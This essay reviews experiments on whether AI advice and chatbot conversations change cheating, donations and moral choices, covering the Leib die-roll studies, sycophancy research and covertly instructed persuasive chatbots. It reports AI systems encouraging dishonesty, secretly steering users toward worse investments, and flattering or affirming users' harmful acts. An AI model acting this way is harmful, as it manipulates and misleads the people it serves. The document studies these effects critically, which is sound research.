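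The main outcome is the share of people who claim a match, which the researchers convert into a lying rate with the full-liar formula. With a one-in-six chance of an honest match, detecting a rise in lying from 20% to 30% requires about 530 people per arm. Showing that the lying rates in two arms differ by less than ten points, if the true rates are equal, requires about 550. Recruiting 600 per arm, or 2,400 in total, allows for some dropout.

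That sample could be too small to detect effects that still matter for a product with a billion users. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take more than 2,000 people per arm. If the instructed model followed its instructions in only one chat in five, as in the earlier example, the effect would be two percentage points, and detecting it would take nearly 13,000 people per arm. The researchers should therefore test how often the model complies before they recruit anyone, and choose another model if it usually refuses.

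Before collecting data, the researchers preregister the main comparison, the ten-point limits and the sample size. The analysis includes everyone who reports, grouped by assigned arm, even if the model refused or the participant typed only a few words. They also publish the number who left each arm, and check whether the conclusion would hold if all the missing participants had claimed a match, or if none had. They use the transcripts to describe what the AI told people, but not to decide whom to include.

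### Deception and research ethics

Researchers can study AI influence with little or no deception. Maier and colleagues told all participants that the study involved no deception and that their partner would be as the instructions described. Leib and colleagues used texts that an AI had actually generated. They also ran a small extra version of the task in which the researchers could see the die rolls, so that they could pay some of the human advisers according to what their readers did.

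Other studies deceive participants. Akbulut and colleagues invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, then corrected the deception with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the AI had incentives that participants did not know about. The researchers treated this as authorised deception, obtained approval from an ethics board, excluded extreme or illegal harms and revealed the incentives at the end. Deception is a particular problem in cheating research, because participants who distrust the researchers may also disbelieve the promise that nobody can see their roll.

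In the four-arm design, the consent form would tell participants that they may talk to an AI, that the AI may have instructions to favour a particular choice, and that the researchers will explain any instructions afterwards. The form would be truthful without revealing who is in which arm. The warning may make people more sceptical of the AI, so the experiment might underestimate the effect of a covertly instructed chatbot.

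Limiting the instructed model to true statements has a similar drawback, because it may then influence participants much less than a model that could lie. GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when it could invent evidence, but by only 4.6 when it had to be truthful. Without the limit, however, the model might tell participants that the researchers approve of false reports, and the researchers would then be deceiving people through the model.

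Costello and colleagues could repair much of the harm from their experiments. Their consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and after the persuasive chat, a second AI rebutted the false claims. In one experiment, this lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. Researchers running a cheating experiment can't undo a participant's lie, but they can explain that they instructed the AI to encourage false reports, pay everyone what they claimed, and confirm that nobody knows who lied. Some participants may still feel guilty about lying for £2, which is a reason to keep the instructed arm no larger than necessary.

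## What written AI advice does to cheating

The main evidence on written AI advice comes from an experiment by Leib and colleagues. People who read a short AI-generated text encouraging them to lie over-reported their die rolls more than twice as much as people who read nothing. AI-generated texts encouraging honesty made no detectable difference. Human-written texts of both kinds had much the same effects.

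The AI texts came from GPT-J, a language model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. It is very small by today's standards, with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its developers trained it to continue text, not to hold a conversation. Each participant read one fixed text and could not reply.

### How people and GPT-J wrote the advice

Leib and colleagues first paid 367 people £1.27 each to write advice for others who would later do the die-roll task. They randomly assigned each writer to encourage either honesty or dishonesty. Writers encouraging honesty could earn a £3 bonus if a reader reported the true roll, and those encouraging dishonesty could earn it if a reader reported a 6. The researchers paid this bonus on only 1% of texts, so even a perfectly persuasive text earned its writer about 3p on average. The writers had to produce at least 50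 words, avoid numbers and not mention their bonus.

The researchers then trained one version of GPT-J on the honest advice and another on the dishonest advice. They wanted a model that neither copied the human texts nor produced gibberish, so they saved each version at five stages of training and chose the fourth. GPT-J generated 302 texts, which went through the same screening for length, clarity and grammar as the human ones. In the coders' check, 79% of the AI texts passed, compared with 57% of the human texts encouraging honesty and 65% of those encouraging dishonesty. GPT-J probably had an advantage because it was trained only on human texts that followed the rules.

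This procedure made the AI and human texts more alike, because GPT-J imitated the human writers and the researchers then removed the weakest texts from both groups. The similar effects of AI and human advice are therefore unsurprising, and the comparison might have a different result with a model that came up with its own arguments.

The appendix by Leib and colleagues lists the 80 texts they used, 20 for each combination of author and message. Several of the AI texts that encourage dishonesty assure readers that nobody will know what they rolled. Some add that it is only a game or that a lie hurts nobody, and most end with a direct recommendation. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of reassurance, excuses and encouragement.

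### What readers reported

The 1,817 readers were new participants, with 185 to 225 in each of the nine arms and 213 in the baseline. Readers in the disclosed arms knew whether a person or an AI had written their text, while those in the undisclosed arms knew only that there was a 50% chance of either. The table shows the average report in each arm, with the standardised report in brackets. Three of the disclosed averages come from the published regression coefficients.

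| Advice | Source undisclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.99 (0.19) | – |
| AI, encouraging honesty | 4.01 (0.20) | 4.07 (0.23) |
| Human, encouraging honesty | 3.93 (0.17) | 3.88 (0.15) |
| AI, encouraging dishonesty | 4.60 (0.44) | 4.62 (0.45) |
| Human, encouraging dishonesty | 4.59 (0.44) | 4.59 (0.44) |

The preprint by Leib and colleagues gives the main averages as 3.98, 4.59 and 4.00, apparently because it cuts off the third decimal instead of rounding.

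In the undisclosed arms, people who read dishonest AI advice reported 0.61 more than the baseline (95% interval 0.33 to 0.89) and 0.59 more than people who read honest AI advice. Both advice groups read a text of similar length about the same decision, so the content of the advice must have made the difference between them.

The share of people reporting a 6 also rose, from 20.7% in the baseline to 32.4% after dishonest AI advice. This raises the estimated share of full liars from about 5% to 19%, though the 95% interval for that increase is wide, from about 4 to 24 percentage points. After dishonest human advice, 38.9% reported a 6, but the difference between AI and human advice was not significant.

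The standardised report rose by 0.24, while the share of full liars rose by 0.14. If the extra lies had all been full lies, both would have risen by 0.14. The larger rise in the report suggests that the advice increased partial lies too. Some of the AI texts may have encouraged partial lies by recommending a number higher than the one the reader had rolled, but not necessarily the highest.

### What the 15% figure means

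Leib and colleagues describe the effect of dishonest AI advice as a 15% boost in reports:

(4.60 − 3.99) / 3.99 = 0.153

The increase of about 15% is in the average number reported, not in the share of people who lied. *AI found to make people 15% more likely to lie, study warns*, Kaye's article in the magazine *The European*, instead presents it as a rise in the likelihood of lying. *Replication Report*, a reanalysis of the experiment by Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), also describes it as an increase of about 15% in "dishonest behavior".

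The 15% figure is misleading because only 0.49 of the 3.99 is above the honest average. Dishonest AI advice raised that excess to 1.10, an increase of about 125%. The 15% also depends on the numbers printed on the die. If the faces had run from 0 to 5, the same behavior would have raised the average by 20%.

| Measure | Baseline | After dishonest AI advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average report | 3.99 | 4.60 | +15% |
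| Excess over the honest average | 0.49 | 1.10 | about +125% |
| Standardised report | 0.19 | 0.44 | +0.24 |
| Reports of a 6 | 20.7% | 32.4% | +12 points |
| Estimated full liars | 5% | 19% | +14 points |

The changes use unrounded figures. In the last row, the increase of 14 points is more informative than the ratio. The 95% interval for the baseline estimate of 5% includes zero, so the ratio could be almost anything, and we can't conclude that the advice quadrupled the number of full liars.

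### Whether it matters who wrote the text

When participants were not told the source, advice to lie produced almost identical averages whether it came from an AI or a human. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.29 to 0.28, so one source could still be considerably more persuasive than the other.

After reporting, readers in the undisclosed arms saw their text again and guessed who had written it, with a chance to win £1 for a correct answer. Of the 803 readers, 401 were right. They guessed "AI" for about 57% of the AI texts and 57% of the human texts, so they couldn't tell the two apart.

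Disclosing that an AI had written the dishonest advice changed the average report by only 0.02. Leib and colleagues conclude that transparency, which many policymakers favour, is not enough to protect people from corrupting advice. The data support a weaker claim, because the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.29 and disclosure could therefore have removed as much as two fifths of the advice's effect. Readers in the undisclosed arms also knew that there was a 50% chance of an AI author, whereas people who meet unlabelled AI text elsewhere may assume that a person wrote it. Comparing the two disclosed arms avoids this problem. People who knew that an AI had written the dishonest advice reported 4.62 on average, and those who knew that a person had written it reported 4.59.

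### When advisers earn the same as their readers

The £3 bonus gave writers in the dishonesty group a reason to push for a 6 in particular. To find out whether this mattered, Leib and colleagues recruited another 207 writers and let them earn whatever their reader earned. These writers were free to encourage honesty or dishonesty. The researchers trained GPT-J on the new writers' texts too, and kept both kinds of advice when they screened the results. Of the 20 human texts they used, 16 encouraged dishonesty, compared with 11 of the 20 AI texts.

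Another 793 people read this advice while the main experiment was running. Readers of the human texts averaged 4.57 when the source was undisclosed and 4.47 when it was disclosed. Readers of the AI texts averaged 4.26 when the source was undisclosed and 4.56 when it was disclosed. All four averages are above the baseline of 3.99, although the difference for undisclosed AI advice just missed statistical significance (p = 0.066).

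These results are about what one would expect if the dishonest texts raised reports by 0.61 and the honest ones had no effect. With 11 dishonest texts out of 20, the average would be 4.32, and with 16 it would be 4.47. The actual averages across the disclosed and undisclosed arms were about 4.41 and 4.52.

Disclosure did not make people more honest here either. Readers who knew that an AI had written their text reported 0.31 more than readers who did not know. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 25, but this is one of several such comparisons, and there was no similar gap in the main arms.

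These four arms are closer to ordinary advice than the main arms, because nobody told the writers what to recommend. Most writers recommended lying anyway, but they stood to gain from it, so these arms don't show what a disinterested adviser would write.

### Norms, excuses and blame

The table shows how participants in the baseline and the undisclosed AI arms rated over-reporting after the task, on scales from 0 to 100.

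| Rating of over-reporting | Baseline | Honest AI advice | Dishonest AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 24.7 | 21.9 | 33.7 |
| Common | 66.0 | 62.9 | 75.1 |
| Justifiable | 29.4 | 28.7 | 41.4 |

Dishonest advice significantly raised all three ratings, while honest advice had no significant effect on any of them. This pattern matches the die-roll reports, and in the disclosed arms it was similar for AI and human advice. When Leib and colleagues added these ratings and a question about responsibility to their regression, the estimated effect of dishonest AI advice fell from 0.59 to 0.40. This may mean that about a third of the effect came from readers changing their minds about what is normal or acceptable. But people gave the ratings after reporting their die rolls, so the ratings are only correlated with the lying, and Leib and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from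 them.

Participants' answers about responsibility give little support to the idea that they lied because they could blame the adviser. On a scale from 0 (fully my responsibility) to 100 (fully the adviser's), readers of undisclosed AI advice averaged 26 after dishonest advice and 24 after honest advice, not a significant difference. Participants who were told the source of the advice assigned about as much responsibility to an AI as to a person.

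Other people do seem to accept advice as a partial excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points and giving 40 of them to a climate charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that favoured one of the options. Another 633 people then learned what kind of advice someone had read and what that person had chosen. They could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish that person, who lost three points for each one spent.

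On average, punishers spent 5.4 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice, 4.3 if the advice had favoured selfishness, and 6.1 if it had favoured generosity. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth. Punishers treated people who followed AI advice as harshly as those who followed human advice, even though they held an AI adviser slightly less responsible than a human one. People still gained by being selfish, because the selfish choice earned them 40 points and even the harshest average punishment took away only 18.

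This experiment does not test whether AI advice makes people more selfish. It had only 60 decision-makers across five arms, and Leib, Köbis and Soraperra recruited them so that the other participants would have real choices to judge. The rules also let decision-makers keep the points openly, without lying.

### Whether advice to be honest fails

Leib and colleagues conclude that AI advice fails to sway people toward honesty. People who read AI advice encouraging honesty, without being told that an AI wrote it, reported an average of 0.02 more than the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.31. Since the baseline was 0.49 above the average expected from honest reporting, the advice could have removed more than half of the over-reporting without the experiment detecting it. If the advice halved over-reporting, this comparison had about a 37% chance of giving a significant result. An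 80% chance would have required about 680 people in each arm.

Combining all four honest-advice arms, as in the equivalence test described earlier, reduces the uncertainty surprisingly little. All four share the same baseline group of 213 people, and chance variation in that group's rolls accounts for most of the uncertainty. Enlarging the baseline group would have improved precision more than recruiting more people to read the advice.

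The honest texts also varied in quality and message. One of the AI texts refers confusingly to "both dices", and another recommends honesty and then encourages readers to get as high a number as possible. About eight of the 20 hint at penalties or at getting caught, including one with the false warning that "the computer can see everything". Others mention that cheating could earn more money, which may have alerted some readers to an opportunity they had missed. If some texts reduced lying and others increased it, the average would hide both effects.

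One result suggests that the honest advice did affect readers. People who had read it rated their guilt at 4 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 in the baseline (p = 0.007). Perhaps a few more of them had been honest, or perhaps honest people felt better about the money they had given up.

Larger experiments show that short texts can reduce cheating, at least when people have to commit to them. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money in a sorting task and reported their own income, and 35% of the reported amount went to the Red Cross as tax. Before reporting, they either ticked a box to accept an oath or typed it out, except for a control group, which had no oath. The researchers knew everyone's true income, so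 they could detect every lie.

Ten of the oaths significantly increased the average share of income that people declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The table uses figures from the preprint by Zickfeld and colleagues to show how many people under-reported in six of the 22 arms, each of which had 920 to 1,030 people.

| Oath | People who under-reported |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| A promise to earn the trust of fellow citizens by being honest | 28.8% |
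| A plain promise to give honest information | 27.5% |
| A pledge written by ChatGPT | 22.3% |
| An acknowledgement that misreporting is forbidden | 21.5% |
| A promise to be honest about income from the sorting task | 18.5% |

The promises about trust and about honest information in general were not among the ten that worked. The most effective oaths left less doubt about what counted as honest in this task. However, no other oath was reliably better than the plain promise after a correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is uncertain. Experts also predicted the ranking poorly. Among the researchers who had helped design and select the oaths, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.07.

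ChatGPT's pledge is the closest thing in this experiment to AI advice to be honest, and it cut the share of people who lied by nine percentage points. But participants had to commit to the pledge, whereas those in Leib and colleagues' study only had to read advice. Zickfeld and colleagues did not test the same words without the commitment, so their results don't show that reading advice to be honest is enough to reduce lying.

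Tests of honesty oaths show how easily Leib and colleagues could have missed a useful effect. On average, the oaths increased honesty by 0.09 standard deviations. The best one increased it by 0.20, or 0.17 after adjusting for the luck that usually contributes to the top result in a large set. The interval for honest AI advice extends to a reduction in dishonesty of about 0.18 standard deviations, so it includes effects as large as almost all of these. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a similar average effect of 0.13 standard deviations across several studies, although in one of them an oath made people less honest.

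### A reanalysis is not a new experiment

In 2025, Deer and colleagues repeated the main analyses on Leib and colleagues' original data, using the same procedures. They obtained the same results, including an effect of dishonest advice and no significant effect of honest advice or disclosure. The results also held when they changed the statistical models and other choices in the analysis.

This makes a coding error or a convenient choice of method an unlikely explanation for the results. But Deer and colleagues analysed the same reports, from the same participants who had read the same 80 texts. If people in the baseline happened to roll low numbers, for example, every reanalysis will include those low rolls. Testing whether the results hold for other people and texts requires a new sample.

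The main finding is unlikely to be due to chance, because the effect of dishonest AI advice is more than four times its standard error. The choice of texts is a bigger concern. Each arm used only 20 texts, each read by about ten people, so a few unusually persuasive texts could account for much of the effect. The main regressions treat every reader as independent, so their confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of texts.

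No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with new participants and a current model. The closest newer study, by Maier and colleagues, used live conversations and measured donations rather than lies. A current model might write much more persuasive advice than GPT-J. It might also refuse to encourage lying, as GPT-5.2 usually either refused to promote conspiracy theories or argued against them in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

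If dishonest advice still raised the average report by 0.61, a repeat of the main comparison would need about 90 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the true effect were half as large, it would need about 360 per arm. Testing whether a new model's advice is more corrupting than GPT-J's would take more people, with nearly 1,400 per arm needed to detect a difference of 0.15 between them.

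## What live conversation with a chatbot does

No published experiment appears to have paired a live chat with a private-report task, although a small or recent one could easily have been missed. The evidence on conversation and cheating therefore comes indirectly, from experiments in which people talked to a chatbot and then decided how much money to donate, whether to hide bad news from a customer, or which investment fund to choose, or said how willing they were to apologise after a conflict. None of these tasks involves misreporting an outcome that only the participant has seen.

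A live chat could influence people more than the fixed texts that Leib and colleagues used, because a chatbot can answer objections and tailor its arguments. It could also influence them less if the chatbot mostly tells people what they already want to hear, by agreeing with, flattering or validating them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

### Donations after a chat

In Maier and colleagues' lottery experiment, 423 of the 572 participants decided how much of the £97 prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, and the others served as human advisers. The AI adviser was ChatGPT-5.5. The researchers explained the decision to it and asked it to stay on topic, but didn't steer it towards keeping or donating the money, so it was close to a default model.

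| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| 95% interval | £21.9 to £29.7 | £24.5 to £32.2 | £26.2 to £34.5 |
| Chats in which the adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Chats in which the adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 | – |

None of the differences in donations was significant. The Bayes factor in favour of no difference was 5.9 for human advice against no advice and 5.2 for AI against human advice. For AI advice against no advice it was only 2.4, which is less than moderate evidence. The paper's title states that neither kind of advice changes incentivised behaviour, but this last result is too weak to support that claim for AI advice.

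People who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less than people who had no adviser, with a 95% interval from about £10.30 less to £1.10 more. A £10.30 reduction would mean the AI cut donations by a third, or 0.43 standard deviations, which is about as large as the effect of Leib and colleagues' dishonest AI advice on reported die rolls.

The comparison between the two kinds of adviser is more reliable, because both groups named a provisional donation before the chat. After adjusting for that amount, Maier and colleagues found a Bayes factor of 4.2 in favour of no difference between the groups. The provisional amounts explained about two thirds of the variation in final donations, so most people seem to have stayed close to their original plan.

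In the chats, the AI usually affirmed what people intended to do, and the amounts it suggested were almost the same on average as those from human advisers. But when the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. Maier and colleagues conclude that it adapted its advice to its users. A model's answer to an isolated question can therefore be a poor guide to the advice it gives in conversation. A model that always recommends honesty when researchers ask about a die roll might be less firm with a user who has explained why she needs the money.

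People rated the AI more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.6 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and its advice more convincing. They also reported that it had changed their minds slightly more, but their donations don't show that it did.

Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed it was human, although the researchers had promised no deception. Everyone with the AI adviser knew it was an AI. The donation results were the same when Maier and colleagues excluded people who doubted their adviser was human. That check is imperfect because people formed their doubts during the chat, so those who remained were no longer a random group.

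Babin and Chauhan did find a difference between human and AI advice in *Chatbot or Humanaut* (2024), a preprint that they later published in a journal. Their participants played three games:

- **Dictator game:** one player decides how much money to give to another.
- **Public goods game:** players contribute to a fund that grows and is then shared equally.
- **Stag hunt:** two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly.

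Players gave, contributed and cooperated more after human advice than after AI advice. This comparison can't show whether AI advice made people less generous than no advice would have. According to Maier and colleagues, this and similar studies mostly used one-way advice, not live conversation.

Selfishness is within the rules in all of these experiments, so even a clear effect on generosity might not extend to cheating.

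### How a sycophantic chatbot can bring people closer together

The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured arguments for the choice each user was leaning towards, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. In a dictator game, for example, people leaned towards sending a stranger either "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount" of $3. Each participant made ten decisions, and the chats lasted about three minutes.

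Without a chat, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by about a fifth. Those who had leaned towards the higher option chose 0.11 standard deviations lower, and those who had leaned towards the lower option chose 0.10 higher. The more sycophantic version left the gap almost unchanged.

Contrary to this result, 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected chats with a sycophantic AI to push people further apart.

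A chatbot that favors the user's leaning can still supply useful information. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported that leaning, but people who had talked to it made smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer, by about 0.12 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with a simple model. Two people start with different ideas of the best choice, and D is the distance between them. The AI has some information about the best choice and slants it towards each person's leaning by an amount b. People expect a slant of e, subtract it, and give what remains a weight of w, between 0 and 1. On average, the chat changes the distance between them by:

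w × [2(b − e) − D]

Suppose one person would send $1 and the other $2, so D is $1, and both give the AI's advice a weight of 0.2. If the AI slants its advice exactly as much as they expect, the distance shrinks by 20 cents. If it slants its advice by 25 cents more than they expect, the distance shrinks by only 10 cents. The chat pushes them apart only if the AI slants its advice by over 50 cents more than they expect, which is half the original distance.

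The model fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for people who used it less. Frequent users may have learned to discount flattery. But the two groups probably differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence.

Conlon and Schwardmann classify eight of the 30 decisions as moral, and these are the most relevant to cheating. In these eight, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations. That effect was not significantly different from zero or from the 0.16 in the other decisions, so we can't tell whether moral choices are harder to influence.

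The same analysis gives a rough idea of whether the chats made people more selfish. In six of the eight moral decisions, the higher option is the more generous, cooperative or open one. The ordinary chatbot moved people who were leaning towards the lower option up by 0.10 standard deviations, which just missed significance, and moved the others up by 0.03. These results show no sign that it encouraged selfishness, although the donations in Maier and colleagues' study point slightly the other way. The more sycophantic version significantly moved people who already favoured the higher option up by a further 0.14, but didn't make people who favoured the lower option choose lower. These are a few results out of many, and for the yes-or-no decisions they use how certain people were about the right option instead of what they chose.

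### Hiding bad news

Of the eight moral decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann's disclosure game comes closest to dishonesty. The participant plays a financial adviser who knows that an investment has a quality of 5 on a scale from 0 to 20. Another participant plays a customer, who has to estimate the quality. The adviser earns 15 cents for every point in the customer's estimate, while the customer starts with $3 and loses 15 cents for every point of error. The adviser can either reveal the true quality or hide it.

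If the adviser reveals the quality, the customer can answer 5, which earns the adviser 75 cents and the customer the full $3. If the adviser hides it and the customer guesses 10, the adviser earns $1.50 and the customer $2.25. Hiding does not always earn the adviser more, because customers know the adviser had a choice. A customer may reason that an adviser would have revealed a high quality, and so guess a low number.

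An adviser who hides the quality makes no false statement, and the rules openly allow silence, so hiding is not a misreport. But the game does tempt the adviser to profit from someone else's false belief, and a chatbot could raise many of the arguments that also apply to cheating. Conlon and Schwardmann looked in the transcripts for arguments on both sides. The arguments for revealing the quality were that openness builds trust, that honesty fits a person's values, and that revealing avoids gaining at someone else's expense. The arguments for hiding it were that hiding could earn more money, and that the immediate payoff is what matters when two people will never deal with each other again.

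The ordinary chatbot did not significantly widen the gap between advisers leaning towards revealing and those leaning towards hiding. Among the 30 decisions, only a question about the price of coffee showed even marginal evidence that it did. But only about 170 people per condition faced each decision, so the margin of error for a single task is roughly 0.4 standard deviations either way, and the experiment could have missed a substantial effect on disclosure.

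We also can't tell from the size of the gap whether more people hid the quality overall. Suppose half of the advisers lean towards hiding it, and 80% of them do so, compared with 10% of the others. In total, 45% hide it. If a chatbot raised these figures to 90% and 20%, the gap would still be 70 percentage points, but 55% would hide it. An experiment on cheating needs to compare total lying in each arm, even if it also looks at how the chat affects people with different leanings.

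### Approval, disapproval and the willingness to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that sycophantic replies changed what people intended to do. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with a chatbot in eight rounds of live chat. One version of the chatbot approved of what they had done, and the other disapproved. Participants then rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

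People who had talked to the sycophantic version were less willing to repair the conflict, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, or about 10%. They also felt more in the right, by about one point. In two further experiments, people imagined a conflict and read a single reply. The effects on their willingness to repair it were two to three times as large.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show what either does compared with no chat. The half-point gap could mean that approval made people less willing to apologise, that disapproval made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral arm, and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

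In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart than people who talked to the ordinary one. Without the no-chat condition, this difference would have suggested that sycophantic AI drives people apart. Including that condition showed that the extra sycophancy had only cancelled most of the convergence seen with the ordinary chatbot.

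The choice of comparison may also explain why the two experiments found different user preferences. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. People may well prefer approval to criticism without wanting more flattery than ordinary chatbots provide.

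Cheng and colleagues also tested how 11 models respond to 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Among the replies that clearly took a side, 47% affirmed the act, but a typical model took a clear side on only about 1,400 of the statements, so it clearly affirmed roughly one in ten overall. Even so, some users who tell a chatbot they plan to misreport a die roll could get approval. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

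### Why intentions and paid choices can differ

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment did not have to apologise to anyone. Rating one's willingness to apologise is easy, whereas a real apology can be embarrassing and may be rejected. The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after disapproving replies and in 50% after sycophantic ones. A letter takes more effort than a rating, but writing one for an experiment still involves little of the embarrassment or risk of rejection that comes with apologising in person.

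People may also give ratings that repeat what they have just read. Someone who has read for eight rounds that she did nothing wrong may give answers that fit the conversation, then apologise when she sees her friend the next day. The bias could also go the other way if a person tells the researchers that she intends to make amends because it sounds good, when the chatbot's approval has made her less likely to do it.

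The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that sycophantic AI changes intentions but not paid behaviour. Cheng and colleagues' participants discussed a personal conflict in which they had reason to defend themselves, while Conlon and Schwardmann's mostly made small decisions about money that they had never faced before. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity is at stake.

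Comparing ratings and behavior in the same people is more informative. Maier and colleagues collected both ratings of the advice and real donation decisions, and the AI's large advantage in the ratings did not carry over to the donations.

### Chatbots that promote a particular choice

A chatbot instructed to promote one option can greatly change people's paid choices. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to decide how much to invest and then to choose between two index funds with different fees. For any given amount invested, one fund always paid more than the other, whatever the market did. The researchers instructed a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the funds, picked at random. Participants did not know about these instructions.

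Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The table shows the share who did so after advice, with about 300 people for each figure.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human who earned a commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The chatbot with no stated owner raised the share of participants who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. In the bank version, participants knew that their choice could earn a bonus for another participant, who played the bank, but they didn't know which fund would trigger it. This warning made no significant difference. Human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote, were less effective than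 the bank's chatbot at promoting either fund.

These are large effects on a paid decision, but little money depended on it. Someone who invested the maximum would lose about 6p on average by choosing the worse fund, according to Greubel and colleagues' payment formula. The funds were also hard to compare, because one charged more for each purchase and the other took a larger share of the final value. Participants wanted the better fund and needed help to find it, so a misleading adviser could lead them to make an honest mistake.

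In a die-roll task, by contrast, participants know what they rolled and which report pays the most, so a chatbot can't make them lie by getting a calculation wrong. It has to change how they feel about lying or how likely they think they are to be caught. Participants who follow advice to lie also gain money, whereas investors who followed bad advice lost a few pence.

Real donations are a closer parallel because they depend more on what people care about than on a calculation. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Their AI was trying to raise money, while Maier and colleagues' adviser had no such aim. But in Google DeepMind's manipulation study, models instructed to win support for a policy did not significantly increase donations to campaign groups.

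### Two explanations and what they predict for cheating

Ordinary chatbots may have had little effect on moral choices because such choices are hard to change in a few minutes of conversation. Another possibility is that nothing led these particular chatbots to push people in one direction.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that moral choices are hard to change. In Maier and colleagues' study, participants mostly kept to the amounts they had planned, even though they found the AI convincing. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot raised many opposing arguments, but its effect on the moral decisions was small and uncertain.

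The better explanation overall is that the AI didn't push people. Maier and colleagues' AI affirmed most people's plans, and when it named an amount, the amount was much the same as human advisers suggested, so people had little to follow or resist. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that AI can change real donations when it is used for that purpose. Leib and colleagues' texts increased cheating without any conversation, so a direct recommendation can increase cheating, at least.

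The table shows what each explanation predicts for a cheating experiment.

| Situation | If conversation barely changes moral choices | If the earlier chatbots merely did not push |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks an ordinary chatbot what to report | About as much lying as with no chat | Less lying if the chatbot firmly recommends honesty |
| A user tells an ordinary chatbot that she plans to lie | About as much lying as with no chat | More lying if it approves, less if it objects |
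| The chatbot has instructions to encourage lying and follows them | Little or no increase | A clear increase |

An ordinary chatbot is more likely to recommend a particular choice about a die roll than about a donation, because the instructions of a die-roll task clearly ask for the truth, while there is no correct way to split a lottery prize with a charity. Many current models would probably tell a user to report the real number. Whether that would reduce cheating is uncertain, since the texts encouraging honesty in Leib and colleagues' experiment had no detectable effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one.

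The average effect could also be zero because the chatbot makes some people more likely to lie and others less likely. Suppose 80% of the people who announce a plan to lie would go through with it if the chatbot made no comment. If the chatbot approves of half of these plans, raising the share who lie in that group to 90%, and objects to the other half, lowering the share there to 70%, the average is still 80%. Researchers who compared only the overall rate in the chatbot arm with the baseline would conclude that the conversation had no effect.

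Finding no difference in lying between people who used an ordinary chatbot and people who had no chat would therefore fit both explanations. A chatbot instructed to encourage lying could distinguish between them, provided it actually does so. If lying still didn't increase, in an experiment large enough to detect a modest rise, that would be good evidence that conversation has little effect on this kind of choice. If lying did increase, the reassuring results from ordinary chatbots would depend on how those chatbots behave, which their developers can change.

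## Reporting to a machine and letting an AI make the report

An AI system can increase cheating without recommending it, either by receiving a report that would otherwise go to a person or by making the report on someone's behalf. Only in the second case can people cheat without telling the lie themselves, by giving an instruction that leads the machine to report a false number. Researchers have found more dishonesty in both situations, although many of the machines they used were much simpler than a modern chatbot.

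### Telling a person or telling a machine

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) had students in Zurich flip a coin ten times, usually at home, and write down the results. A table showed whether heads or tails won each flip. Students earned two Swiss francs (about $2) for each win they reported, up to 20 francs. The researchers randomly assigned 468 students to different ways of reporting, in 2013 and with new students in 2014.

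| How students reported | Wins reported in 2013 | Wins reported in 2014 | Estimated cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a person, by Skype call without video | 53.5% | 54.0% | 7.6% |
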